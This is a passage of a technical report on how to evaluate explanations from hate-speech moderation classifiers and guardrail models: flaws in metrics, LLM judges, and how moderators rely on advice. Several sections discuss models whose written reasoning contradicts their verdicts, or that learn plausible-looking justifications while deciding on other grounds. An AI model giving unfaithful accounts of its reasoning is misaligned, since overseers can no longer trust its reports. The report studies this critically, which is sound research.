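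The annotators did not rate the consistency score or the total score. When the model disagreed with the dataset's label, they tended to side with the model if its explanation had a high total score.

### What the score rewards

The consistency score reuses the quotation and group scores, so one omission lowers the total twice. In the vermin example, naming a group adds 0.25 directly and another 0.25 through consistency. When Hu and Lee delete the group's name from a perfect explanation, the total falls by the same amount, from 1.0 to 0.5. They describe consistency as a diagnostic indicator and not an independent contribution, but it makes up a quarter of the total. It also accounts for 46% of the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B on HateXplain, more than any other component.

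Because of the threshold, a small drop in the quotation score can cause a large drop in the total. If an explanation names a group and its quotation score falls from 0.30 to 0.29, the total falls from 0.825 to about 0.57.

The heavy weight on naming a group works poorly for the vermin post, which doesn't identify "those people". A careful explanation would state that the group is unclear and score 0.36, while one with a guess of "Albanians" could score 0.86, because the printed formula compares the explanation with a list of groups and not with the post. The human annotators were told to check for the correct group, so they could catch a guess that the software would miss.

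Good paraphrases also score poorly. The sample rationale from OpenAI's guide, "Content compares a protected class to animals, which is dehumanizing", would probably score 0 because it quotes nothing from the vermin post, names no specific group and lacks the expected concluding phrase. Adding a quotation and a standard conclusion would raise the score without improving the reasoning, so developers who train a model on this metric may mostly teach it a format.

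A high total also doesn't mean that the decision was right. One post in HateXplain casually uses a racial slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed, and its label is "non-hateful". A model flagged the post, and its explanation, which quoted the slur and named the group, scored the maximum of 1.0. Hu and Lee treat such cases as a reason to recheck the label, though they concede that annotators may have read the word as in-group slang. If the annotators were right, the model should not have flagged the post.

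### Posts that are not hateful

Under the formulas as printed, the consistency rule prevents an explanation for a "not hateful" decision from scoring above 0.75. An explanation passes the rule only if its quotation score is below 0.3 and it names no group, which keeps its total below (1 + 0.3 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 0.575. An explanation that fails the rule can score at most (1 + 1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.75.

For the pest-control advertisement "Rats are vermin, send them packing", a useless explanation can get a higher total than a good one. Suppose a language model correctly calls the post "not hateful", with a probability of hate of 0.10. A good explanation would quote "Rats", the word that makes the post harmless. Masking that word might raise the probability to 0.75, which gives a quotation score of 0.35 and a total of 0.34. A useless explanation might quote "packing", and masking that word might change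 the probability by only 0.01. Its quotation score would be 0.99 and its total 0.50. If it also needlessly mentioned that the advertisement does not attack people from Albania, its total would rise to 0.75.

The paper's appendix has one worked case with a "not hateful" decision, about a demand to cut immigration. It scores 0.5, which fits the cap. But the table lists a quotation score of 0 and a group score of 1, and the accompanying text reverses them.

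The published averages don't fit the printed formulas. For example, GPT-4o's average scores on HateXplain are 0.980 for group and 0.866 for consistency. Each explanation gets either 0 or 1 on each score, so at least 84.6% of the explanations must have received 1 on both. The formulas allow that only when the model classifies a post as hateful, which means GPT-4o would have classified at least 1,159 of the 1,370 posts that way. Only 688 posts are labeled hateful, so at least 471 decisions would have been wrong. Accuracy could then not have exceeded 0.66, but the reported accuracy is 0.766.

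The software presumably applies a different rule to "not hateful" decisions than the paper does. Perhaps it counts them as consistent when the quoted words had little effect, which would make more sense. Until someone compares the code with the formulas, it seems safer to use HateXScore only for hateful decisions and to report the components separately. Even then, new scores calculated from the printed formulas shouldn't be compared with the published totals.

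### Reasoning that contradicts the verdict

HateXScore does not check whether an explanation's sentences support the verdict. *SMARTER* (2025), which presents a method for training toxicity classifiers to explain their decisions, reports that a small share of explanations contradicted the predicted label or its definition. Some Llama models described offensive sentiments in a HateXplain post and then labelled it normal. T5 models contradicted themselves less often, typically by asserting a label at the start and rejecting it at the end. On a dataset of implicit hate, both kinds of model sometimes justified one label with the definition of another.

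The same fault occurs in models that reason from a supplied policy. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, studied guardrails, which are models that screen what users ask a chatbot and what it answers. They distinguish two errors:

- *Under-enforcement* means that the reasoning identifies a harmful risk but the verdict is "safe".
- *Over-enforcement* means that the reasoning finds the content acceptable but the verdict is "unsafe".

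Both errors occurred in a model trained on examples with written reasoning. Verdicts were also less accurate when the reasoning was less consistent with the policy and the verdict. If the same holds for social media posts, a platform could send cases where the reasoning contradicts the policy or the verdict to a moderator. This would take little extra effort and would be useful even if nobody trusted the reasoning as an explanation.

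To reduce the errors, Wang and colleagues had a teacher model write reasoning for training examples, discarded reasoning that fitted the policy or the verdict poorly, and trained a smaller guardrail on the rest. They also adjusted the internal parts of the guardrail that they had linked to reasoning and verdicts. For the larger of their two main versions, F1, a measure of accuracy, rose from 69.9 to 81.6 on prompts, and consistency also improved.

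Reasoning can be consistent without being faithful, however. The teacher received the correct verdict before it wrote the reasoning, so the guardrail learned from justifications written after the decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may learn to write plausible reasoning while basing its decisions partly on something else, and the internal adjustment is meant to prevent this. Leaving it out lowered F1 only from 81.6 to 81.1. Because a model can be accurate for reasons it never writes down, this result is little evidence of whether the adjustment made the reasoning more faithful.

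### Asking the model about its reasons again

Mothilal and colleagues tested a model's written reasons by asking it follow-up questions. They first asked the model whether a text was toxic and why. They then showed it its own reasons and asked whether more were needed. The last step depended on the model's answer. If it had called the text toxic, they asked whether each reason would be enough by itself. If it had called the text harmless, they removed one reason at a time and asked whether something was missing.

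Llama-70B, the largest of the four models, confirmed its full set of reasons for more than 90% of the texts. Llama-8B rated its reasons sufficient for about 40% to 60% of the texts, yet supplied additional reasons at least 80% of the time. Ministral-8B rated its original reasons sufficient only three times across five datasets. Its responses often repeated that the text was toxic instead of answering the question.

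All four models did poorly on the questions about single reasons. On HateXplain, Llama-8B had the best average score for treating one reason as enough, 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Llama-70B scored 0.115. Mothilal and colleagues argue that any one toxic element is enough to cause harm, and they conclude that the models fail to capture how individual reasons relate to a verdict.

That standard seems too strict for many explanations. A model might give two reasons for flagging the vermin post: that "those people" refers to an ethnic group, and that "vermin" compares its target to pests. Neither reason is enough alone, because many harmless posts mention ethnic groups and the pest-control advertisement mentions vermin. A model that answered "insufficient" would therefore lose points for a correct answer. The finding that models add reasons after declaring their list complete is more convincing,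 because doing so is a contradiction by any standard.

Even a perfectly consistent model could give explanations that don't reflect its real reasons, since it can easily repeat an invented justification that is already in its input. The metrics also require the probabilities of the words the model writes, which many commercial services don't provide. The tested models have up to 70 billion parameters but are no longer recent.

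### Moderation from a written policy

OpenAI says developers can use the written reasoning of gpt-oss-safeguard to understand how the model reaches its decisions. This is a claim about faithfulness, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), which warns about hallucinated reasoning, does not test it.

The report gives accuracy figures for a test in which the model received several policies at once and had to label the content correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded in 46.3% of cases and the smaller one in 43.6%, compared with 43.2% for gpt-5-thinking. These figures measure only the accuracy of the labels, not the reasoning behind them.

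OpenAI did not directly train the reasoning to meet any standard. This may leave it untidy, but rewarding a model for good-looking reasoning could teach it to produce such reasoning regardless of how it decides. *ConsisGuard*, by contrast, selects reasoning for its quality. No result reported so far shows which approach gives moderators a more accurate account of how the model decides.

Newer work mostly measures whether a system identifies the violated rules, which is easier than scoring a written explanation. *LPG* (2026) presents a guardrail that returns the numbers of the rules a text violates, such as "unsafe, policy 3", which a tester can compare with the correct ones. *AdaGuard* (2026) likewise measures verdicts and rule identification, and states that its analysis does not verify whether the generated explanations are factually correct. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), which covers images with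 text, separately tests the model's intermediate claims about the conditions in a policy, because free-form reasoning is hard to check against those conditions.

A model that cites the correct rule may have chosen its verdict first and then picked the rule that fits best, much as a platform does when it adds a rule to a traditional classifier's decision. The deletion test can help check this if text is deleted from the policy instead of the post. In *SafePyramid* (2026), for example, gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy and the conversation as separate inputs, so a tester can change one without changing the other.

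Suppose rule 3 forbids comparing people to animals and the model cites it for the vermin post. The tester deletes rule 3 and runs the model again. If the verdict changes to "allowed", the rule mattered. If the model still flags the post and now cites rule 5 on calls for exclusion, the post may break both rules, or the model may have decided without using either. Deleting rule 5 as well would help to separate these possibilities. If the model still flags the post when no relevant rule remains, it is relying on something other than the policy. This test is simple to run, but a changed verdict doesn't show that every sentence of the reasoning is true.

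### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of explanations is slow, so researchers often give the job to another language model. Wang and colleagues had an evaluator model rate each piece of reasoning on two questions, whether it applied the policy correctly and whether the verdict followed from it. They combined the two ratings as:

consistency = λ × policy rating + (1 − λ) × verdict rating

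A judge of this kind can do both tasks from the text it is given, which includes the policy, the post, the reasoning and the verdict. It could detect that rule 3 doesn't mention vermin, or that the reasoning describes a post as harmless but the verdict is that the post breaks the rules. It cannot determine what caused the verdict, for the same reason that human raters couldn't.

The results of *ConsisGuard* give further reasons for caution. The average rating for prompts rose from 8.02 to 9.39 after training, apparently on a scale up to 10, but the researchers had used the same two criteria to select the training examples, so a rise was to be expected. In another comparison, the untrained model has a rating of 8.39 instead of 8.02 with identical accuracy figures, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A more common training method, which shows the model pairs of better and worse answers,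 reached 9.65, higher than *ConsisGuard* itself. Wang and colleagues think that kind of gain may be superficial, a fair worry that also applies to their own ratings. They recommend more human validation and using several judges.

*TRACE* (2026) is a benchmark that annotates the evidence for safety judgements about prompts, reasoning and final answers. It shows that current guardrail models also struggle to extract the evidence that supports their own judgements. A model with this weakness would probably be a poor judge of whether someone else's explanation cites the right evidence.

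Human ratings can reveal faults that a consistency check would miss. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), annotators rated written explanations of hate speech from 1 to 5 for relevance, completeness and correctness. Some commented that the explanations exaggerated how toxic a text was. In Greek, the system raised more false alarms, and its explanations more often contained irrelevant or incorrect information. If a model wrongly flags a post and then produces reasons that support the flag, a consistency check will find no conflict between the explanation and the verdict.

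## Combining several scores into one judgement

Deletion tests, comparisons with human rationales and stability tests each produce their own scores, but a developer choosing between two systems has to make a single decision. This is easy if one system is better on every score, but often neither is.

### Two methods with different strengths

The May 2026 comparison by Muscato and colleagues includes two ways of training BERT on the human rationales in HateXplain. Masked rationale prediction, which Kim, Lee and Sohn (2022) introduced in *Why Is It Hate Speech?*, hides the annotators' marks on some words of a post and trains BERT to guess them before it learns to classify posts. Supervised rational attention, from Eilertsen and colleagues, trains one attention head to focus on the marked words while BERT learns to classify.

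| Score | Better if | Masked rationale prediction | Supervised rational attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap F1 | higher | 0.141 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.479 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.067 | −0.013 |
| AUPRC | higher | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Soft comprehensiveness | higher | 0.652 | 0.442 |
| Soft sufficiency | lower | 0.145 | 0.283 |

The plain average of overlap F1, comprehensiveness and reversed sufficiency (1 − sufficiency, so that higher is better) is 0.518 for masked rationale prediction and 0.656 for supervised rational attention. Masked rationale prediction scores higher if comprehensiveness gets enough weight. That means more than 56% of the total if overlap F1 gets none, or more than 79% if overlap F1 and reversed sufficiency share the rest equally.

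The choice of metrics can also change which method scores higher. With the weights still equal, the average of AUPRC and the two soft scores is 0.751 for masked rationale prediction and 0.637 for supervised rational attention, which reverses the earlier result.

Rescaling can have the same effect. If a developer averages only comprehensiveness and reversed sufficiency, supervised rational attention scores higher than masked rationale prediction, 0.715 to 0.706. If the developer first rescales each score so that the best of the ten configurations gets 1 and the worst gets 0, masked rationale prediction scores higher, 0.847 to 0.828. Comprehensiveness varies less than sufficiency across the ten configurations, so after rescaling, a difference of 0.01 in comprehensiveness changes the average more than the same difference in sufficiency.

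The comparison is also less direct than it appears in the table. The hard scores and AUPRC for both methods are identical to those in the original papers, so Muscato and colleagues probably copied them. Kim and colleagues used the dataset's official test posts, whereas Eilertsen and colleagues made their own split, so the two methods may have been tested on different posts.

Both scores also depend on the explanation method. When Kim and colleagues explained their classifier with LIME instead of attention, it scored 0.483 on comprehensiveness and −0.012 on sufficiency. With LIME, masked rationale prediction still leads on comprehensiveness and practically ties on sufficiency. Neither score should therefore count as a property of the classifier alone.

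### How far the scores agree

Muscato and colleagues calculated correlations between scores across their configurations, ten for HateXplain and nine for the Portuguese comments.

| Pair of scores | HateXplain | Portuguese comments |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap F1 and token F1 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Overlap F1 and AUPRC | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | −0.52 | −0.74 |
| Soft comprehensiveness and soft sufficiency | −0.67 | −0.90 |
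| Comprehensiveness and soft comprehensiveness | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Sufficiency and soft sufficiency | −0.46 | −0.21 |

They interpret the negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency as a trade-off, but it seems to mean that both scores improved together. Their appendix uses the standard definition of sufficiency, in which lower values are better. Recalculating the correlations from the published scores, without reversing any signs, gives the same −0.52 and −0.74. Configurations with higher comprehensiveness therefore tended to have lower, and so better, sufficiency scores.

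The evidence from HateXplain is weak, though. One configuration has the worst score on both measures, and leaving it out changes the correlation from −0.52 to +0.19. With only ten configurations, a correlation also has to be stronger than about ±0.63 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The Portuguese result is more robust, since the correlation stays at −0.60 or stronger whichever configuration is left out.

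Plausibility and faithfulness do not reliably improve together. In the published HateXplain scores, overlap F1 has almost no correlation with comprehensiveness (−0.11). Its correlation with sufficiency is −0.56. Lower sufficiency scores are better, so configurations that matched human rationales more closely tended to do better on this measure.

Overlap F1 and token F1 are correlated, so including both in a total roughly doubles the weight of plausibility.

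### Averages, minimums and profiles

A weighted average multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results:

total = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …, where the weights add up to 1

The formula lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, an extra 0.20 in plausibility cancels a loss of 0.20 in comprehensiveness. HateXScore takes a plain average of its parts, so a high score on one part can similarly offset a low score on another.

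Averaging the scores is a problem because plausibility can be much easier to improve than faithfulness. The gain in overlap F1 from Eilertsen and colleagues' training would alone raise an average of three scores by 0.17, even if the highlights reflected the classifier's decisions no better than before.

Minimum thresholds prevent such trade-offs by requiring an explanation method to pass on every criterion. The hypothetical example below compares two methods of explaining the same classifier. The word-list method highlights any word on a fixed list of insults, without using the classifier. The deletion method removes groups of words and highlights those whose removal lowers the classifier's score. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

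| Criterion | Word list | Deletion method | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Normalised comprehensiveness | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Normalised sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Stability (top-word overlap) | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Plain average | 0.60 | 0.59 | |
| Passes every minimum | no | yes | |

The word list has the higher average, but it fails the thresholds and the deletion method passes them. If random highlights score 0.14 on comprehensiveness and 0.33 on sufficiency, the word list is hardly better than chance at showing what the classifier used. Its average is high because it matches the annotators and highlights the same words every time.

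A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, would rank these two methods correctly (0.47 for the word list and 0.58 for the deletion method). A very low score reduces a geometric mean more than it reduces a plain average, but high scores can still partly make up for it.

Thresholds have their own weaknesses. With a minimum of 0.40, a method that scores 0.39 fails and one that scores 0.41 passes, although the difference may be noise. The choice of threshold can also determine the result. A minimum comprehensiveness of 0.40 admits both masked rationale prediction and supervised rational attention, while 0.45 excludes the latter. It seems best to set minimums for faithfulness relative to random highlights, and for plausibility relative to how well annotators agree.

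A profile lists the scores side by side without a total, so the reader sees every score but has to make the decision. Sometimes the reader can narrow the choice without weighting the scores. Of the ten HateXplain configurations, four are each worse than some other configuration on all three of overlap F1, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a developer who cares about those three scores can drop them. Choosing among the remaining six requires deciding what matters most.

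A developer can combine these approaches by publishing the full profile, using minimum scores to exclude unfaithful methods, and applying weights only to the methods that remain.

### Judging highlights by what the words mean

*Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues, 2024) presents TOWER, which gives a single verdict without combining separate scores. TOWER treats a prediction as trustworthy if the highlighted words are related in meaning to the predicted label. The procedure has four steps.

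1. Take a text that the classifier labelled correctly. TOWER skips wrong predictions because it counts them as untrustworthy by definition.
2. Explain the prediction with LIME and keep up to five or ten of the words that most supported the label.
3. Compare each word with the name of the label, using five word-embedding models. These represent words as lists of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts are close together. Each model classes the pair as related, unrelated or, if the result is near its threshold, undefined.
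4. Combine the results across models and words into a verdict of trustworthy, untrustworthy or undefined.

The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" is an example. One embedding model gave "Post" a similarity of only 0.054 to "Christianity" and 0.065 to "Atheism", so an explanation made up of words with such low similarity would count against the prediction.

Cho and colleagues first tested TOWER on about 1,600 simple classifiers, many of which they had trained on deliberately spoiled data. In one version, they added one irrelevant sentence to texts of one class and a different one to texts of another. As the share of spoiled texts rose, TOWER's trustworthiness score fell for all 20 combinations of dataset and classifier type. But they had picked TOWER's settings from 96 options for the steepest falls, so a good result on this test was likely.

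TOWER matched human judgement poorly. Three of the researchers labelled explanations from eight datasets, none about hate speech. Of the 328 cases they kept, they considered 293 trustworthy, 21 untrustworthy and 14 undefined. TOWER identified only 40% of the trustworthy cases, and only 14% of its "untrustworthy" verdicts were correct. Its "trustworthy" verdicts were correct 92% of the time, but labelling every case trustworthy would have been correct 89% of the time.

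Vague label names seem to have contributed to the mistakes. About half of the clear mistakes came from datasets with the labels "positive" and "negative". The labels "hateful" and "offensive" may be just as hard to match with particular words.

*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Lam, Cho and colleagues, 2024; journal version July 2025) describes TOKI, a successor to TOWER. TOKI first explains training examples to find keywords for each label, then compares highlighted words with those keywords. On HateXplain with LIME, it recognised 96% of the trustworthy predictions and 66% of the untrustworthy ones. A version without keywords, which compared words only with the label name as TOWER does, recognised 1.4% of the trustworthy predictions.

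For this test, Lam and colleagues called a HateXplain prediction trustworthy if at least half of the highlighted words were in the human rationale. TOKI can therefore often predict plausibility, which is useful when nobody has marked the posts, but the result provides little evidence about faithfulness. The test was also slow, at about 140 seconds per prediction on a laptop, mostly because of LIME.

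TOWER would probably miss much of what matters in hate speech. "Vermin" is closer in meaning to "rats" than to "hateful", so TOWER might reject a good explanation of the vermin post. "Send", "them" and "home" are harmless on their own, and TOWER doesn't account for how they combine.

A more worrying mistake is the opposite one, where TOWER approves an explanation that reveals a biased classifier. This could happen if the embedding model was trained on web pages where "Muslims" often appears near abuse, because the model may then associate the word with "hateful". A reclaimed slur could cause the same mistake. Because TOWER skips wrong predictions, it would also never check the pest-control advertisement that the classifier wrongly flagged.

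### A reporting protocol

A report on moderation explanations should name the classifier, the explanation method, the highlight length, the test posts and the rule for merging human rationales, since each can change the scores. It should also give each score next to the score for random highlights of the same length.

Every score also needs a confidence interval. One source of uncertainty is the choice of test posts. To estimate it, a tester can draw a new sample of the same size from those posts, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When comparing two methods, the tester should use the same posts for both and calculate an interval for the difference between their scores.

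Training is another source of uncertainty. Eilertsen and colleagues report a comprehensiveness of 0.454 on the Portuguese comments, averaged over five random seeds. The standard deviation is 0.114, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.60. A single training run could easily have made the method look much better or worse than it does on average.

An evaluation should report results separately for each targeted group and dialect, along with the number of posts. Small groups will have wide intervals. For example, if a group has 40 posts and their comprehensiveness scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, the interval is about ±0.09.

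The classifier's own performance on posts about these groups belongs in the same table. One measure estimates how often a classifier scores a toxic post mentioning a group higher than a normal post mentioning the same group. Combined over several groups, this measure was 0.714 for supervised rational attention and 0.815 for masked rationale prediction, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Supervised rational attention, whose highlights matched human reasons better, was therefore worse at telling abuse of a group from harmless mentions of it.

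Evaluations need to report results for wrong decisions separately because those are the cases a moderator has to catch. Muscato and colleagues chose the 40 posts for their human ratings from four conditions, which combined a right or wrong label with a right or wrong rationale. This is a good design, but they don't compare the ratings across the four conditions, as a full report would.

Testers should also disclose when they remove difficult cases, and report results both with and without them. Eilertsen and colleagues did this for 335 test posts whose labels they considered potentially inconsistent. Without those posts, accuracy rose from 0.696 to 0.814 and overlap F1 from 0.539 to 0.561. They acknowledge that some of the posts may reflect legitimate disagreement.

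The minimums should depend on who will read the explanation. The figures below are only examples, and a platform would need to set its own by testing explanations with the people who use them.

| Reader | Comprehensiveness minus random score | Token F1 | Top-word overlap after harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | at least 0.30 | no minimum | no minimum |
| Moderator | at least 0.20 | at least 0.40 | at least 0.50 |
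| User deciding whether to appeal | at least 0.20 | at least 0.50 | at least 0.70 |

The auditor has no minimum for plausibility or stability because strange or erratic highlights may reveal faults in the classifier, though rerunning the explanation on the same post should still produce matching highlights. A moderator needs highlights that make sense at a glance. The user has the strictest stability requirement because an appeal is hard to write if the stated reason changes whenever the platform processes a slightly different copy of the post.

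## Measuring trust and reliance

An experimenter can test explanations on moderators by asking how much they trust the system, observing whether they change their answers after seeing its advice, having them predict its next decision, and checking whether their final decisions improve. Questionnaires are the easiest to run and are usually used first.

### Asking people how much they trust the system

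Körber's questionnaire on trust in automation has 19 statements, and people rate how far they agree with each. The statements cover six subjects:

- how reliable and competent the system seems
- how understandable and predictable it seems
- how readily the person trusts automation in general
- what the person thinks of the developers' intentions
- how familiar the person is with such systems
- how much the person trusts this system

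Only two of the 19 statements belong to the last subject. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) had people judge offensive tweets with a classifier's help and averaged all 19 answers into one trust score. Averaging can hide an effect. If an explanation raised both direct trust ratings by one point and changed nothing else, the score would rise by only 0.11. It is also unclear whether a total score means anything. A copy of Körber's project notes on Ecosyste.ms lists that question as future work, along with validating the English version. Until someone settles it, reporting the six subjects separately seems safer.

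The two direct statements are the closest to what researchers studying moderation want to know, but they are the least tested. Körber cut 57 candidate statements down to 17 and added these two after the analysis, according to an independent review, HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025).

Questionnaire answers also predict behaviour only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on the system more followed its advice more often, but their answers explained 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

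Explanations can also change how people rely on a classifier without changing the trust they report in a questionnaire. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from a classifier. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with LIME highlights, yet people who saw the highlights took correct advice more often. People who trusted the classifier more were also more likely to take its correct advice, but they were worse at resisting its wrong advice, so a rise in trust does not by itself show that people are relying on the classifier more appropriately.

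### Watching whether people change their answers

Experimenters can observe reliance directly by having people judge each post on their own, then showing them the system's advice and letting them revise their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance, 20 of which used this design. Eight reported how often people switched their answers, and eight reported how often people agreed with the system. Neither measure shows whether people were right to switch or agree. A moderator who agrees with the system on 87 of 100 posts may have copied it or reached the same verdicts independently.

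Papenmeier and colleagues used a narrower count. Their participants labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled the same tweets, described as "very similar" ones, with the classifier's labels attached. The researchers counted how often people switched from a correct label to the classifier's wrong one, divided this by the number of chances to do so, and called the result observed trust. In this report's terms, it measures over-reliance, because it leaves out everyone who followed the classifier to a correct answer.

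Asking people to answer alone first also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues warn that people may stick to an answer they have already given, so the design may understate over-reliance. This matters for moderation if moderators see the post and the score together. The researchers suggest estimating the missing first answer from posts that other people have judged without advice, although this is also an approximation.

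### Testing whether people can predict the system

An explanation that teaches people how a classifier works should help them predict what it will do next. To test this, an experimenter shows people some posts with decisions and explanations, then gives them new posts and asks what the classifier will decide. The new posts should come without explanations, because highlighting a word such as "vermin" would reveal the classifier's decision.

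A moderator who has learned that the classifier flags every use of "vermin" can predict that it will flag a pest-control advertisement that uses the word, and will be ready to overrule it. But a moderator can also predict many of the classifier's decisions without understanding it. If the two independently agree on 69 of 100 posts, the moderator can score 69% by always predicting that the classifier will agree with them, so the 31 posts on which they disagree are a better test of whether the moderator understands the classifier.

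Asking people whether a system is predictable is no substitute for testing whether they can predict its output. Two of the classifiers in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment always gave opposite labels, with accuracies of 0.97 and 0.03, so anyone who could predict one could predict the other. Yet participants who saw no explanations gave the accurate classifier an average predictability rating of 3.2 and the inaccurate one 2.1. They seem to have rated how often they agreed with each classifier.

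Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which explanations made people faster and better at predicting a classifier's decisions. They add that the same people took part in several conditions, so practice may account for some of the gain. Predicting a decision is also different from knowing whether it is right, and a moderator needs to do both.

### Checking whether final decisions improve

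The most obvious measure is the accuracy of the final decisions, which 16 of the 22 studies reported. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer for every post, but annotators often disagree about the correct answer for hate speech. Accuracy also combines two effects. An explanation may help people recognise good advice, or it may just make them follow more advice, both good and bad, which raises accuracy whenever the extra advice they follow is right more often than wrong.

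Schemmer and colleagues separate these effects by looking only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the system's. They calculate two ratios:

relative AI reliance = initial errors corrected after correct advice / all initial errors followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice / all initial right answers followed by wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and the ideal is 1 on both. The researchers call the pair the *appropriateness* of reliance. They reserve *appropriate reliance* for a yes-or-no standard, which people meet if they are more accurate with advice than either they or the system would be alone.

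Papers use different terms for the same behavior, so published figures need careful reading. Raees and Papangelis show that when a person gives up a wrong answer to follow correct AI advice, some researchers call it "correct AI reliance" and others call it "beneficial over-reliance".

### An invented case of 100 posts

Suppose a moderator judges 100 posts as hateful or not and gets 79 right before seeing the system's advice. The system gets 80 right.

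| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator alone right | 64 | 15 |
| Moderator alone wrong | 16 | 5 |

The system's advice can correct an error on 16 posts and mislead the moderator on 15. The next table compares the results with and without explanations.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Right answers abandoned, out of 15 | 3 | 6 |
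| Switches to the system | 11 | 18 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Posts right in the end | 84 | 85 |

With explanations, the moderator switches to the system's answer 18 times instead of 11, but accuracy rises by only one point. The explanations lead the moderator to correct four more errors but also to abandon three more right answers. A study that counted only switches would report a large effect even though accuracy barely changed. The two ratios show that the moderator has become more willing to follow the system whether it is right or wrong.

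The explanations make things worse if the harm from abandoning a right answer is more than a third greater than the benefit of correcting an error. The yes-or-no standard doesn't reflect this trade, because 84 and 85 are both higher than the moderator's 79 and the system's 80.

A simpler measure of over-reliance counts every wrong final answer that matches the system's. By that measure, the moderator over-relies on 8 of the system's 20 errors when shown no explanations and on 11 when shown them. Both counts include five posts that the moderator got wrong before seeing any advice, so the system didn't mislead the moderator on those.

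Real experiments have found similar patterns. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so the gain must have come from cases where the advice was right. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a sharper trade-off. Explanations with examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations that only marked features, but reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

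Schemmer and colleagues' own result looks better. With LIME highlights, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance did not change significantly (71.9% to 69.5%). They conclude that people did not simply follow more advice. That may be right, but the rise was only just significant, and by their figures self-reliance could have fallen by as much as ten percentage points. People also did not meet the yes-or-no standard, because their accuracy was not significantly higher with advice than without it.

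All these calculations assume that nobody changes an answer that agrees with the system, as the moderator's answer does on 69 posts in the invented case. Papenmeier and colleagues' data suggest that this assumption can fail. When their 76%-accurate classifier came with randomly highlighted words, people who had chosen the same correct label as the classifier abandoned it in 5% of cases, and people who had made the same error corrected it in 19%. At those rates, the moderator would lose about three of the 64 shared right answers and correct about one of the five shared errors. The net loss of two posts is bigger than the one-point gain from explanations. Some of the changes in the study were probably lapses, because participants thought they were judging new tweets. Experimenters can check the assumption by separately reporting changes on posts where the person and the system agreed.

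### Traps in the design

An accurate system makes few errors, so people have few chances to over-rely on it. With Papenmeier and colleagues' best classifier, each participant had only one chance to adopt an error, and each condition had about 32 participants. If a third of the participants in a condition adopted the error, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 16 percentage points on either side of that estimate.

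Schemmer and colleagues avoided this by choosing reviews so that each person saw eight correct and eight incorrect pieces of advice, although their classifier was 86% accurate. However, accuracy in such an experiment does not carry over to the platform. If half of the system's advice in the invented case were wrong and the moderator behaved as before, the explanations would lower accuracy by five points instead of raising it by one. The ratios should carry over better, but only if people treat a system that is often wrong the same way as one that is rarely wrong.

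Another mistake is to leave out the condition with advice but no explanation. The moderator in the invented case judges 79 posts correctly alone and 85 with advice and explanations. Without the advice-only condition, a researcher might credit the explanations with all six additional correct judgments, when five came from the advice. A study that only compares two kinds of explanation has a similar problem, since both may be worse than no explanation.

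The bad explanations used in experiments need more careful design than they usually get. The only unfaithful explanations Papenmeier and colleagues tested were random highlights of four words per tweet. The classifiers gave those four words alone the same label as the full tweet in 72% to 77% of cases, so the highlights still carried some information. People can also notice that random words make no sense, but it is much harder to notice that a fluent sentence is false. Papenmeier and colleagues recommend also testing explanations that look meaningful but are unfaithful. Without them, an experiment shows little about whether people can detect unfaithfulness.

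Random highlights are still useful as a control. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) re-analysed an older experiment on deceptive hotel reviews and found that LIME highlights raised people's accuracy by 0.10 and random highlights raised it by 0.07. The intervals overlap, so much of the benefit may not have depended on which words LIME chose.

Empty reasons in ordinary language can also influence people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 study by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz in which people complied with a request more often if it came with a reason, and an empty reason worked almost as well as a real one. Langer and colleagues attributed this to a mindless habit of complying whenever someone gives a reason. When complying had greater consequences, people paid attention, and the quality of the reason affected whether they complied.

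A moderator with a few seconds per post may well be in the mindless state. A moderation experiment should therefore include an empty explanation, such as "This post was flagged because it met the criteria for flagging". If moderators follow the system as often with that sentence as with a real explanation, the content of the real explanation is not why they follow it.

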